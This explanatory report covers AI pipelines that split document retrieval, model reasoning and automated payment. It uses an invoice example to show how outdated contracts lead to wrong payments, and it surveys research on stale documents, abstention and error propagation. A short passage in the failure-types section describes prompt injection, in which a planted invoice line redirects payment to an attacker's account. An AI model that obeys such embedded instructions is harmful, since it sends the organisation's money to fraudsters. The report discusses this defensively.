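# AI systems that split retrieval, reasoning and action: how failures spread and where to control them

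## What the three-stage chain is and why it is split

Many organisations automate office work by joining three kinds of software. One finds the relevant documents, one works out what they imply, and one acts on the result in the systems that manage the organisation's money, stock and customer records. Earlier automation mostly covered the last step, while people did the reading and deciding. Language models made it possible to automate those too, so a misread contract can now lead to a mistaken bank payment that no one has checked.

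### The parts

A language model is a program that takes in text, called a prompt, and generates text in reply. Weber (2026) writes in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that it "cannot act; it can only produce text". To have an effect, the model writes a tool call, which is text that names a function and its parameters, such as a database search for a supplier's name. The surrounding software, which holds the passwords and connections, runs the function and can feed the result back to the model.

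An agent is most commonly defined as a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reasons about the next step, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it judges the task complete. Weber finds that the field has not agreed on a definition, and some writers call any component that answers a prompt an agent, even if it uses no tools.

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model access to documents it did not see in training. In the original form, software cuts a document collection into passages and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts each question the same way, picks the passages with the most similar vectors and pastes them into the prompt. The model only writes the answer. In the newer, agentic form, a model chooses what to look for and calls search engines or databases as tools. A retrieval agent does this as a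 separate stage and passes what it finds to the next one.

Robotic process automation (RPA) uses scripts, called bots, that follow fixed rules. They operate business software through its screens much as a clerk would, by opening a form, filling in the fields and pressing submit. UiPath, which sells RPA software, describes bots as "deterministic, rule-based" and agents as "probabilistic, adaptive" in *About agents*.

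Fixed rules are not enough when a case needs judgement. *ProAgent* (Ye, Cong and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for putting agents inside RPA workflows, gives the example of a spreadsheet of unlabelled business lines. The workflow had to send a chat message about each line that served consumers and email a report about each line that served companies. A rule could not easily tell from a free-text description which kind a line was, but a language model could. The paper's system, itself an agent, built the workflow from a written request. It placed one model at the branch and another at the report-writing step, and left the routine steps to ordinary code.

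An orchestrator starts each stage, passes the work along and records the result. UiPath's *What you get with Maestro Orchestrate* lists retries, exception handling and live tracking of each case among the functions of Maestro, the company's orchestrator. Researchers also use the word for a language model that plans a task and delegates pieces of it to other models, but the orchestrator of a business process can be plain software with no model in it. Such workflows usually start on an event or a schedule and then run unattended. Designers may add human checkpoints, but nobody inspects the intermediate results outside those checkpoints, as Weber observes.

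### One invoice, from arrival to payment

Suppose a manufacturer has a contract to buy a part for €12. It and the supplier later sign a replacement contract that cuts the price to €10, but the old contract stays in the manufacturer's document store alongside the new one. The supplier then delivers 1,000 units and mistakenly invoices them at the old price, for €12,000.

The chain starts when the invoice arrives. The orchestrator opens a case and sends the invoice to the retrieval agent, which searches for the agreed price. The reasoning model reads the invoice and whatever the search returned, then writes a payment order specifying the supplier, the amount and the account. The orchestrator hands the order to the action layer, where a bot opens the accounting system, enters the three values, submits the payment and returns a confirmation number. The orchestrator files the number and closes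 the case.

| Stage | Receives | Produces | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval agent | The invoice and a search task | Passages from contracts and records | Nothing in the business systems, but it selects what the reasoning model reads |
| Reasoning model | The invoice and the passages | An order with payee, amount and account | Nothing directly, but it sets the content of the payment |
| Action layer | The order | A payment and a confirmation | The accounting system and the bank balance |

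If the search returns the new contract, the reasoning model multiplies 1,000 by €10, calculates that the supplier has billed €2,000 too much, and orders a payment of €10,000. If the search returns the old contract, the €12 price on the invoice matches the contract, so the model orders a payment of €12,000 and the bot pays it.

This failure is awkward because everything looks orderly afterwards. The price comes from a genuine signed contract, the order matches the invoice, and the payment matches the order. The mistake also began in a stage that could not make payments.

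Real chains can contain more conversions than this one. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examines a workflow that tracks invoice payments, built on *n8n*, a platform where users assemble automated workflows from ready-made blocks. Character-recognition software turns the uploaded invoice into text, a model from the Claude family extracts the fields, further steps check and route the output, and a human reviewer marks the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archives it. The model receives only the text, not the uploaded file, so if the software misreads a digit, the model receives the wrong digit.

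### The argument for splitting

The best-known advocate of the split is Daniel Dines, UiPath's founder and chief executive. His reason is that language models are nondeterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. That is tolerable in a recommendation, but a transaction changes the underlying system, and "transactions should be 100% reliable", Dines told VentureBeat. So in his design an agent analyses the request and recommends an action, a person approves the recommendation, and a bot executes it.

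Another of Dines's reasons is that an agent that only makes recommendations does not need unrestricted access to the company's systems. He said his clients worry about the "unlimited agency" of agents. He also said that agents might become reliable enough to take over some actions, but gradually.

He has since extended the argument from payments to automation in general. In *‘People will have to steer all this AI’*, Dina (2026) reports his advice not to use AI for work that ordinary software does reliably, because a company can test software and get the same answer every time. In an interview a few days later, he compared AI to cars and automation to trains, which are less flexible but carry far more, faster and more reliably (summarised in Dina, 2026, *Daniel Dines on AI agents, tokenless automation and having no plan B*). In his view, AI may write and repair the software but should not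 run every step.

Dines reduces the chain to a slogan in his August 2026 book, *The Work That Remains*: "AI proposes. Humans decide. Automation executes." An extract on startupcafe.ro (2026) describes a case similar to the invoice example. A person reviews the evidence for an update because the vendor is strategic and the amount is unusual, and accepts the update. Automation then posts the correction, writes the audit entry and notifies the buyer, following the same steps in every case.

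Dines has a commercial interest in this design because UiPath sells the bots and the orchestrator it calls for. His claim that no client would risk letting agents transact is also a seller's account of his own customers. According to Dina (2026), in *UiPath founder Daniel Dines has written a book*, Dines declares this bias. He predicts that by the end of 2028 any large regulated company that runs high-consequence work autonomously will do so inside an engineered environment, not with a general agent added to old systems. He writes that his framework will be weaker if broad deployment proves him wrong.

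People who don't sell bots have reached similar designs. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that keeps card details away from the model. The program pauses, asks the user for the card number, tests it with a standard checksum and stores it in a variable. Later steps read the variable, so no model has to retype the number. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) goes further and treats the boundary between model and script as movable. Agents handle a new kind of task at first, using 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per run. Once the records of those runs show that a procedure works, the system extracts it as a fixed workflow that calls no model. Measurements also give scripts some support. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues found that a script was slightly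 more accurate than an agent and about 13 times faster at fetching breast-scan reports from a laboratory's web portal, whose interface was stable.

Still, determinism guarantees only that the same order produces the same action, not that the order is right. A bot that receives an order for €12,000 will enter €12,000 every time, even if the amount is wrong, and a protected variable that holds an old price will deliver that price unchanged. The split removes variation from the last step but not from the two before it. Dines's design therefore relies heavily on the person in the middle to catch a bad recommendation.

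### The argument for a single agent

In the rival design, a single agent reads the documents, decides and acts. VentureBeat noted that others in the industry see agents as the next step in automation, and see acting on the user's behalf as their whole purpose.

The clearest engineering argument against splitting work among agents came from Walden Yan of Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) argued that systems of several agents break because each agent has only part of the context. If two agents each build half of a simple video game, one may draw a background in the wrong style while the other builds a character that does not fit it. Passing messages between them is not enough, in his view, because every action involves decisions that nobody wrote down. His default was one agent with one continuous context, so that it can still draw on everything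 it has read and done.

One of Yan's examples applies to the handoff between a reasoning model and an action layer. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model apply it to the file. The small model often misread the description because of slight ambiguities. By 2025, Yan wrote, a single model more often decided on the edit and applied it in one action. An RPA bot avoids this problem because it accepts only structured fields, but those fields limit what the reasoning model can pass on. For example, an order with a payee, an amount and an account has no place to note that the contract the model relied on is three years old.

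In the invoice example, a single agent could notice the old contract's date, search for a later one and find the €10 price before paying. In a split chain, the reasoning model can get that second search only if the orchestrator lets it send a question back to the retrieval agent. But the single agent can also make payments while it reads text that outsiders wrote.

Whether a single agent or a multi-agent system performs better depends on the conditions. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with five multi-agent designs on questions whose answers require several linked facts, giving each the same budget of reasoning tokens. The single agents matched or beat the multi-agent systems across three model families, except when something degraded the single agents' use of the context.

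That exception matters, because models do get worse as their context fills. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, turn the trade-off into a rule. Let *A* be the total reliability that a single agent loses because its context keeps growing, beyond what agents with fresh contexts would lose on the same steps. Let *h* be the reliability lost at each handoff, and *n* the number of handoffs. With the losses measured as logarithms of success probabilities, so that they add up from step to step, splitting pays when

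*A* > *n* × *h*.

Anchan and Sen tested the rule on a ledger in which some transactions referred to earlier ones only by an identifier. One version of the system used a single agent throughout. The other started a fresh agent every five transactions, with a short handoff note from its predecessor. After 20 transactions, the split system had the final balance exactly right in 64% of ledgers, compared with 49% for the single agent. After 50, the figures were 18% and 4%, and after 100 they were 10% and 0%. They estimated from separate measurements that splitting begins to help at around ten transactions, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

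This result probably doesn't carry over very far to invoices. The test used one small model and divided a long job among identical agents, whereas the three-stage chain divides a short job by function. Paying one invoice takes only a few steps, so there may be little context burden to relieve, though a bundle of long contracts would change that. Control is a stronger reason to split a payment process than better answers are, because only one component can move money and its owners can test that component in advance.

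In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) partly revises his position, reporting that groups of agents work in practice when a single agent makes all the changes and the others contribute only analysis. At Cognition, a reviewing agent that starts with no shared context finds an average of two bugs in each batch of code that Devin submits. The three-stage chain partly fits this advice, because only its action layer makes changes. But its reasoning model still sees only what the retrieval agent selects, and Yan lists the transfer of context between agents among the problems that remain open.

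### Three kinds of failure

A wrong payment can come out of the chain in three ways, and they call for different defences.

An **honest error** is a mistake that nobody planted. The €12,000 overpayment is one, because the search returned a genuine but outdated version of the contract and the later stages relied on it. A misread digit or a faulty calculation by the reasoning model is also an honest error.

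A **hostile instruction** is text placed in the material to make a model obey it. For example, an attacker might add a line to the invoice telling the reader to send the payment to a new bank account. An accounts clerk would treat that line as a suspicious claim, but a model may follow it as a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attacker can also study a defence and reword the line until it gets through. Overbilling alone is not a hostile instruction, even when it is deliberate fraud, because the false price reaches the model as data and moves through the chain just as an honest error would.

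An **execution fault** occurs when the system carries out a correct order incorrectly. For example, the reasoning model orders a €10,000 payment, but the bot types the amount into the wrong field because the accounting system has a new screen layout. Or the payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, so the orchestrator retries and pays twice. Comparing the order with the accounting record can expose such faults. It does not flag the €12,000 payment, because the order and the record agree.

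## How missing, outdated and misleading documents enter the chain

The €12,000 payment goes wrong during the search. A search for a contract price can return nothing relevant, only an outdated version, two conflicting versions, or a passage on the right subject that is wrong. Models cope fairly well with an empty search but do much worse when a plausible document contains the wrong answer.

### From the index to the prompt

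Retrieval starts when software builds the index, a searchable store of passages and their vectors, long before the invoice arrives. A contract left in an email inbox never enters the index, so no search can find it. In the invoice example, the index holds both contracts and the software treats them alike. *ContextNest* (2026) points out that the standard design has no version control and keeps no record of which version of a document informed an answer. Companies can add both, but only as a separate layer.

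A search can also return text that a later amendment has replaced. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) gives the example of a 2020 construction contract whose clause 4.2 requires Grade 25 concrete. A 2022 amendment deletes that clause and substitutes one that requires Grade 30 waterproof concrete underground. The deletion appears only in the amendment, so the original contract still contains clause 4.2 word for word, and a search for the concrete grade can return it.

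Next, the retrieval agent writes a query, perhaps containing the supplier's name, the part number and "agreed unit price". Nothing in that query favours the newer contract. If the agent also copies the €12 from the invoice, the old contract may match slightly better.

A query can also retrieve a document but miss the one that cancels it, because the second document's wording differs from the query's. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a security engineer who asks whether a flaw in the software library lodash is still unpatched. The search returns the original report of the flaw. The note announcing the fix ranks 420th out of 2,300 documents, because it describes a release and a version number and does not use the vocabulary of the question. A price search could miss a letter headed "Revised Annex B" for the same reason.

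The ranking then barely separates two contracts that differ only in price, because their vectors are nearly the same. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from 30 days to 60, where both versions score almost identically against the question.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) measured the similarity of 98 pairs of statements on a scale where identical vectors score 1. Statements that contradicted the original scored 0.81 on average, and those that restated it scored 0.80. Changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does, so no similarity threshold can reliably separate updates from repetitions.

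Retrieval sometimes does worse than chance at ranking the right version of a document. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) asked a standard system about a setting in version 2.0 of the software library PyTorch. The system ranked the page for 2.0 last of seven because that version lacked the setting, and the pages for later versions that described it matched the question better.

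In the last step, the software selects which passages to send to the reasoning model. If it sends only the top-ranked passage, a tiny difference in score decides which price the model gets. If it sends several, both prices probably get through. Either way, the model receives passages, not whole contracts. If the contract's date is on page 1 and the price table is on page 9, the model receives "unit price €12.00" with no sign that the price is old.

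### An empty search

A model that finds no answer in its documents can abstain, or decline to answer, but early results were discouraging. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if its information supports a plausible answer to the question. The models tested often answered wrongly when the context was insufficient. They also abstained less overall when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 19%.

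Joren and colleagues found that models correctly answered 35–62% of questions for which the context was insufficient, partly from what they had learned in training. They therefore rejected a rule of always abstaining in such cases. Instead, they combined a sufficiency rating with the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain, which raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 2–10%. Always abstaining when the context is insufficient does make sense for a question about a private contract price, because the model cannot have learned the price in training and would be guessing without a supporting passage.

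More recent results are better, at least when nothing in the documents looks like an answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, August 2026) tested three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each model saw the same questions with good, degraded, missing and misleading evidence, and had to state in every reply whether it was answering or abstaining. When the evidence was missing and the models were told to abstain if the context was insufficient, they answered at most 1% of the questions. The forced choice may help explain why they were more cautious than the larger models of 2024. The insufficient contexts in the earlier study also often contained part of an answer.

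In the invoice example, if the search returns nothing about the part, the reply will probably be that no price was found, provided the order format allows such a reply.

### A relevant passage that is wrong

For the misleading condition, Setiawan took a passage that answered the question and changed the answer, for example by replacing the singer Tami Lynn's name with Anne Archer's. The altered passage went into the prompt with four others that contained no answer, so nothing in the prompt contradicted it. The correct response was to abstain.

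Given the instruction that had worked for missing evidence, the models answered 41.6% of these questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were right. The answer rate ranged from 14% to 74%, depending on the model and the set of questions. Telling the models to reason first about whether the context was sufficient lowered the average only to 37.8%.

The instruction fails because it tests whether the context contains enough information, and a fluent passage with a wrong name in it passes that test. The 2024 definition of sufficiency deliberately allows such errors, because a system in use has no correct answer to compare with. The superseded contract is sufficient by that definition because it names the supplier, the part and a price.

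A business can produce inaccurate passages without an attacker, through a mistyped price list or a scanned contract in which software misread a digit (hostile documents are covered later). Similarity search ranks these passages as highly as accurate ones because it measures only whether a passage is about the right subject.

Setiawan also tested a conflict check. The model answered once with the documents and once from memory, and abstained if the two answers disagreed and its confidence in the answer from memory was high. This cut the share of questions answered to 13.3% when the evidence was misleading, but also from 79.3% to 33.4% when the evidence was good. A less strict version used a second model to look for contradictions between the passages and the answer from memory. With that version, the system answered 14.0% of the questions with misleading evidence and 54.7% of those with good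 evidence.

Neither check would help much with the invoice, because the reasoning model has no memory of the contract price. In a similar situation in one of the tests, the smallest model, Phi-4-mini, declined to answer from memory on 95% of one set of questions, and the conflict check barely changed its results on those questions.

### An outdated passage on its own

Unlike Setiawan's altered passages, an outdated document is genuine and was once correct. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (September 2026), Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger studied how such documents affect models that already contain the correct information. They collected 317 verified reversals of knowledge from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One of the legal reversals is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end judicial deference to federal agencies.

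They count an answer as poisoned only if the model answers correctly without retrieval and then fails to give the correct answer after reading one outdated document. The poisoning rate is therefore

poisoned answers ÷ questions answered correctly without retrieval.

Questions that the model would have got wrong anyway do not enter the calculation.

On the medical questions, a neutrally presented document, labelled with its year, flipped 30% of correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% from Qwen2.5-7B. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Businesses will find that instruction hard to avoid, because a company that wants payments to follow its contracts will tell the model to rely on the documents. Setiawan's prompts also told models to answer only from the context.

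Greater knowledge gave little protection in medicine. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, answered 92–100% of questions correctly across the fields without retrieval, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It lost a much smaller share in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), although those samples are small. The medical figure therefore does not represent every kind of document.

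These rates probably understate the danger to the invoice. The study measured how often a document overrides knowledge the model already has, but a reasoning model has no knowledge of a private price to weigh against the old contract. When Ahmed and colleagues gave models a current document on medical questions the models had previously got wrong, they adopted its answer 97–100% of the time. If the old contract listing €12 were the only document retrieved, the model would probably adopt its price just as often.

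The natural remedy is to show the model the dates. To test this, the researchers took 50 reversals with a known changeover date and presented the same old document with two question dates, one when its advice still applied and one after it had lapsed. A model that used the dates correctly would give the old answer for the first date and the new answer for the second. Some prompts gave only the dates, and others also stated when the old advice stopped applying. The table shows how far the rate of old answers fell between the two dates, where 1 is a perfect switch and 0 is no change.

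| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A document's date records when someone wrote it, but whether it still applies depends on what happened afterwards. Many old contracts, for example, are still in force. If the prompt includes only the documents' dates, the model has to guess whether a change has occurred. If it also includes the date when a document's advice lapsed, the model only has to compare two dates.

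Experiments on the models' internals support this reading. When the researchers swapped the internal state at the question date between the two prompts in the larger models, the preferred answer switched too. The components involved also took part in ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers.

A model may judge a document correctly but not act on that judgement when it answers. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, though it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When given the outdated documents and told to follow them, it failed on 35 of the 53 questions it could answer unaided.

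### Both versions at once

If the search returns both contracts, the right price is at least in the prompt. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much that helps. The models read numbered statements and were told that a higher number replaces a lower one on the same subject. For each of 74 questions, one prompt contained the latest statement and three unrelated ones, and the other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete version.

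Both models answered every question correctly without the obsolete statement. When it was present, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for the larger Qwen3-14B. All 50 new errors repeated the obsolete value, although the prompt also contained the current value and the rule for choosing between them.

Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of 100 questions dropped from 45% to 32% as the allowance for retrieved statements grew from 64 tokens to 512, even though the newest statement was present every time. If a system misses a contract and its designer responds by returning more passages, the system may therefore retrieve the contract but still answer incorrectly.

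Results may be somewhat better with invoices. The statements were invented, and the obsolete ones often matched common knowledge. In one case, the "current" author of *The Marriage of Figaro* was Thomas Kyd and the obsolete one was Beaumarchais, its real author. Some of the errors may therefore reflect what the models learned in training, which would not favour €12 over €10. However, the mistaken invoice also gives the price as €12, so two of the three documents the reasoning model receives contain the same wrong price.

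### Dates, filters and retired records

Because models handle old documents unevenly, keeping those documents out of the prompt is safer. The mildest approach is to favour recent documents in the ranking. Ahmed and colleagues tested a formula that weighted similarity and recency equally and added a small bonus for wording that announced a replacement. With correct dates, it lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but 53% to 61% of answers were still poisoned. Without dates, the gains nearly disappeared. With wrong dates, the system never selected the current document.

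Sorting strictly by newness can also reduce accuracy. *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) tested this with 130 changes to software. Putting the newest statements first nearly eliminated stale answers, but accuracy was only 51%, compared with 62% for plain retrieval. Recent statements on other subjects probably crowded out the relevant ones, and the model attempted only 72 of the 130 questions. A purchasing department that files contracts every day would have the same problem.

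A filter is stricter, because it removes the wrong versions before the ranking begins. Stuhlmann and colleagues found that organising documents by version and searching only within the right one raised accuracy by 21 to 47 percentage points. A simple filter on version labels reached 85.5% accuracy, compared with 86.1% for their graph of documents and versions without its record of changes. Companies that already store contracts with basic labels may therefore be able to get similar accuracy without building a graph.

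The filter needs the right date, which is not always today's. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) includes a question about an auditor whose negligence in March 2020 cost a company €1.2 million. The correct answer depends on the €1 million liability cap in German law at the time, not the €1.5 million cap introduced later. On questions like this one, which draw on several legal provisions, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the correct outcome 26% of the time without documents, 64% with web search and 79% with a system that took the date from the facts and used only the law in force on that date. Web search did noticeably worse on older cases than on recent ones.

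The same applies to invoices. If the supplier delivered the 1,000 units before the price cut took effect, €12 may well be the correct price, and a system that always picks the newest contract would underpay. The filter should use the date that determines the price under the contract, such as the order or delivery date.

*Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026) describes a format for contracts whose terms change midway. Each version of a clause has a start date and an end date, though the latest version may omit the end date. The software rejects gaps and overlaps between versions, so at most one price applies on any given date.

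The most thorough approach is to retire a record as soon as its replacement arrives. Yadav's system, presented in June 2026, breaks each statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as a part, its unit price and €12. When a statement arrives with the same subject and relation but a different value, the system gives the old record an end date and a link to its successor. Ordinary searches return only active records, while the old ones remain available for questions about the past.

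When Yadav required the model to answer, plain retrieval gave the outdated value for 15–40% of questions across four sets of software facts. Removing retired records reduced this to 0–3%. This is the best result for any of the fixes, but the conditions were favourable. Yadav sells the product, used a single model with 7 billion parameters, and wrote the facts to a template in which only one value changed. The software processed about 97% of those replacements correctly, compared with about 44% on messier sentences.

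In Yadav's October study, the system answered 98.5% of questions correctly after ordinary changes, but only 10.8% after old statements appeared a second time, as they would if someone reopened an old file. The system had treated each repetition as a new change. The supplier's mistaken invoice could cause the same error, because it gives the price as €12 after the new contract has set it at €10. A system that takes prices from invoices as well as contracts would record a price rise.

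A rule against reviving retired values restored accuracy to 97.7%, but it would also block a genuine return to €12. Yadav proves that no fixed rule can always distinguish a genuine return from an outdated mention using only the values and their order. In both cases, the system sees €12, then €10, then €12 again, so it must give the same answer, which will be wrong in one of them. To distinguish them, the system needs provenance, the record of which source, version and step a piece of information came from, because a signed amendment can change a price but an invoice only mentions one.

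Leaving the old value in the prompt can reduce accuracy even when it is clearly labelled. In the October study, accuracy fell from 95% to 85% when the context said that a value "was" one thing and "is now" another. The model was small, and Ahmed's results suggest that larger ones handle an explicit boundary much better. Still, there is little reason to show a payment system an expired price that it does not need. Designers also have to test the search and the reasoning model together, since *StaleBench* (2026) found that a retrieval fix can look strong on its own but become harmful once a model reads the results.

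All of these fixes depend on a person or software correctly recording what replaced what. Models can help with simple labels. Stuhlmann and colleagues got nearly the same results whether a model or ordinary software extracted the version details. Applying amendments is harder. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites tests in which models had to write a statute's new text from the amending instructions. The models got it exactly right for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

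In the invoice example, the crucial fact is the date the €12 price ended. The old contract cannot contain it, because nobody knew about the replacement when the parties signed. The new contract states or implies the date, and someone has to add it to the old contract's record. If the clerk who files the new contract skips that step, a filter that treats a missing end date as "still in force" will admit both contracts, and the reasoning model will have to choose between €12 and €10.

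## How the reasoning model turns a wrong fact into an order

Suppose the search has returned only the old contract. The reasoning model has the invoice, a passage that lists a unit price of €12, and an instruction to write a payment order. It can do everything right with these inputs and still order the wrong payment. The order will contain almost none of the clues that could expose the mistake.

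### From a passage to three fields

The model gets from the passage to the order in five steps, though it may run several of them together in one reply.

| Step | Result | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | The agreed price is €12 | The contract's date and version |
| Calculation | 1,000 × €12 = €12,000 | The document behind the price |
| Judgement | The invoice matches the contract | The strength of the evidence |
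| Decision | Pay in full | Any doubts, and alternatives such as holding the payment |
| Order | Payee, €12,000, account | The reasons for paying |

Most of the damage happens when the reasoning model treats a passage recording what two companies agreed on a particular day as a statement of their current terms. The match between invoice and contract is then weaker confirmation than it looks, because the supplier's billing system may well have taken its €12 from the same superseded contract. If so, the invoice is not independent evidence.

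The order has no field for the contract's date, and its amount could mean 1,000 units at €12 or 1,200 units at €10. The model's written reasoning may still name the contract, and the orchestrator may log that text, but the bot receives only the order.

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this kind of gap. An action is supported only if the agent has established, before acting, every fact the action requires about the exact item concerned. If an agent looks up one charge and then tries to refund another, the refund is unsupported, even if both charges are $49.99. The €12,000 order is unsupported because nobody established that the contract was still in force. It would have been unsupported even if the price had not changed and the payment had been correct.

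The researchers tested five recent models, each paired with two kinds of agent software, on 656 cases. When the models only had to judge a proposed action, they were right in 78–98% of cases. When they had to gather the evidence themselves and then take one action, they succeeded in 31–61%. The comparison is rough because the two settings used different cases. Single actions usually went right once the agent had the evidence. Failures often began during the investigation, when an agent stopped too early or acted before it had the evidence.

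### Why the order passes a format check

Before the bot receives the order, software can test it against a schema, a machine-readable description of the required fields and permitted values. The schema might require a positive amount with two decimal places and an account number of the right length. The €12,000 order passes because a wrong amount has the same form as a right one. A stricter rule requiring the amount to equal the invoice total would be worse, because it would pass €12,000 and reject the correct €10,000.

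Format checks are very good at enforcing the rules they contain. In *SilentProbe*, Li and Guo (2026) sent deliberately altered requests to live commercial services from 27 vendors. When a request broke a machine-checkable rule, the service reported the error in all 111 cases. When the rule appeared only in the documentation, 44 of 61 requests failed silently. Moving a list of permitted terms from the documentation into the schema reduced the failure they were studying from 88 of 88 runs to 0 of 89.

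The current contract price is much harder to write into a schema than a list of terms is, because the price differs for every part and changes with every amendment. A field can also have a value that the schema allows but that is wrong for the case. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes a request to log an incident under the category "software". The model omitted the category, the system filled in its default, "inquiry-help", and the call succeeded.

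*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models' output fits the required schema and how often its content is correct. It tested 21 models on extracting data from articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score. Its output fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right, and only 46.9% of its records had every value right.

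Those figures overstate the risk for a three-field order. The scoring rejected "United States" where the answer was "American", most of the records were complex, and the researchers turned off the models' reasoning where they could. They also work for a company with its own model in the ranking. Still, passing the schema was clearly weak evidence that the values were correct. In tests on business emails, *LLMStructBench* (2026) found that changing the prompting strategy shifted errors between invalid structure and wrong values, so designers who see fewer rejected orders can't assume that fewer orders contain wrong values.

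### What a model does with a plausible wrong value

A model could in principle notice that a value looks odd and check it. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested whether agents do this by intercepting an agent's first tool call and changing one argument to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent then saw the weather for Manchester and could repeat the call. Gurram compared 1,085 of these runs with unaltered runs of the same model on the same task.

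The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. These figures include many runs in which the agent never made a working call, so there was nothing to corrupt. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and none of its calls failed validation, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Across all pairs, 286 answers went from right to wrong, and in 157 of those the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. The tools were simulated, and the models, which ranged from GPT-3.5-Turbo to o3-mini, are now old.

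Newer models have the same weakness. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, replayed nine e-commerce workflows from industry up to a chosen point. There they gave the agent either the correct value, a plausible wrong one, or a visible failure such as an error message. Across 167 such points and ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the results were:

| Value the agent received | Tasks completed correctly (range across models) |
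|---|---|
| Correct | 72–83% |
| Visible failure | 51–56% |
| Plausible but wrong | 28–40% |

Every model did better with a visible failure than with a plausible wrong value. A retrieval agent that reports "no current contract found" is therefore more useful to the next stage than one that passes on its best guess.

The agents noticed the wrong value in only 21–34% of runs. When they noticed it and called the source again, they completed 66% of tasks, compared with 39% when they noticed it but did not call again. Telling three of the models to treat every tool result as potentially unreliable led them to notice more errors and call the source again more often, but they completed only slightly more tasks.

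The invoice is probably a harder case than these. The test let an agent recover the correct value by asking again, but a second search of the same index may return the same old contract. Zhang and colleagues excluded outdated values from the test, arguing that an agent cannot recognise one without dated evidence.

Some wrong values don't change the result. In one workflow, average viewing times of 64 and 77 seconds both cleared a 60-second threshold. A rule that sends every invoice above €5,000 for review would likewise flag both €10,000 and €12,000. But when the value is the amount to be paid, any error changes the payment. By the researchers' count, 146 of the 167 wrong values would have changed the business result.

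Errors persist mainly because models work from their own earlier mistakes, not because they reason poorly. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested models on chains of tool calls in which each result determined the next call. On six-step tasks, a small Llama model made 57.2% of its calls correctly when the researchers supplied a correct history, but only 17.9% when it worked from its own earlier results.

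That drop overstates the loss of ability, because the scoring accepted only the values that an error-free chain would produce, and a model with a wrong number had no way to reach them. The researchers then rescored the calls, giving credit whenever a model continued correctly from the number it had. By that measure, an earlier mistake lowered the Llama model's accuracy by about 15% and another small model's by about 32%, with wide margins of uncertainty. Much of the time, then, the models were reasoning correctly from a wrong number, as the reasoning model does when it multiplies 1,000 by €12.

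### Whether another model repairs the error

A designer might respond by adding a second model to review the first one's work. How much this helps depends on the pass-through rate, the share of one stage's errors that the next stage adopts instead of rejecting or correcting.

In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, June 2026), chains of two or three models wrote about ten encyclopedic topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The researchers split every answer into single factual claims. They scored each claim by combining a comparison with reference facts and a language model's estimate of whether the claim was unsupported. The average over all claims was the answer's hallucination score *h*, between 0 and 1, where lower is better.

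They then used three measures of how the score changes along a chain of *L* models:

- relative propagation, the proportional change at one handoff: (*h*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ₋₁) ÷ *h*ᵢ₋₁
- cumulative change, from the first model to the last: *h*_L − *h*₁
- the amplification factor, the last score as a multiple of the first: *h*_L ÷ *h*₁

Errors shrank on average as the text moved along the chain, the opposite of what the title suggests. The average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 in the 250 three-model chains, an amplification factor of 0.64, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the 250 two-model chains.

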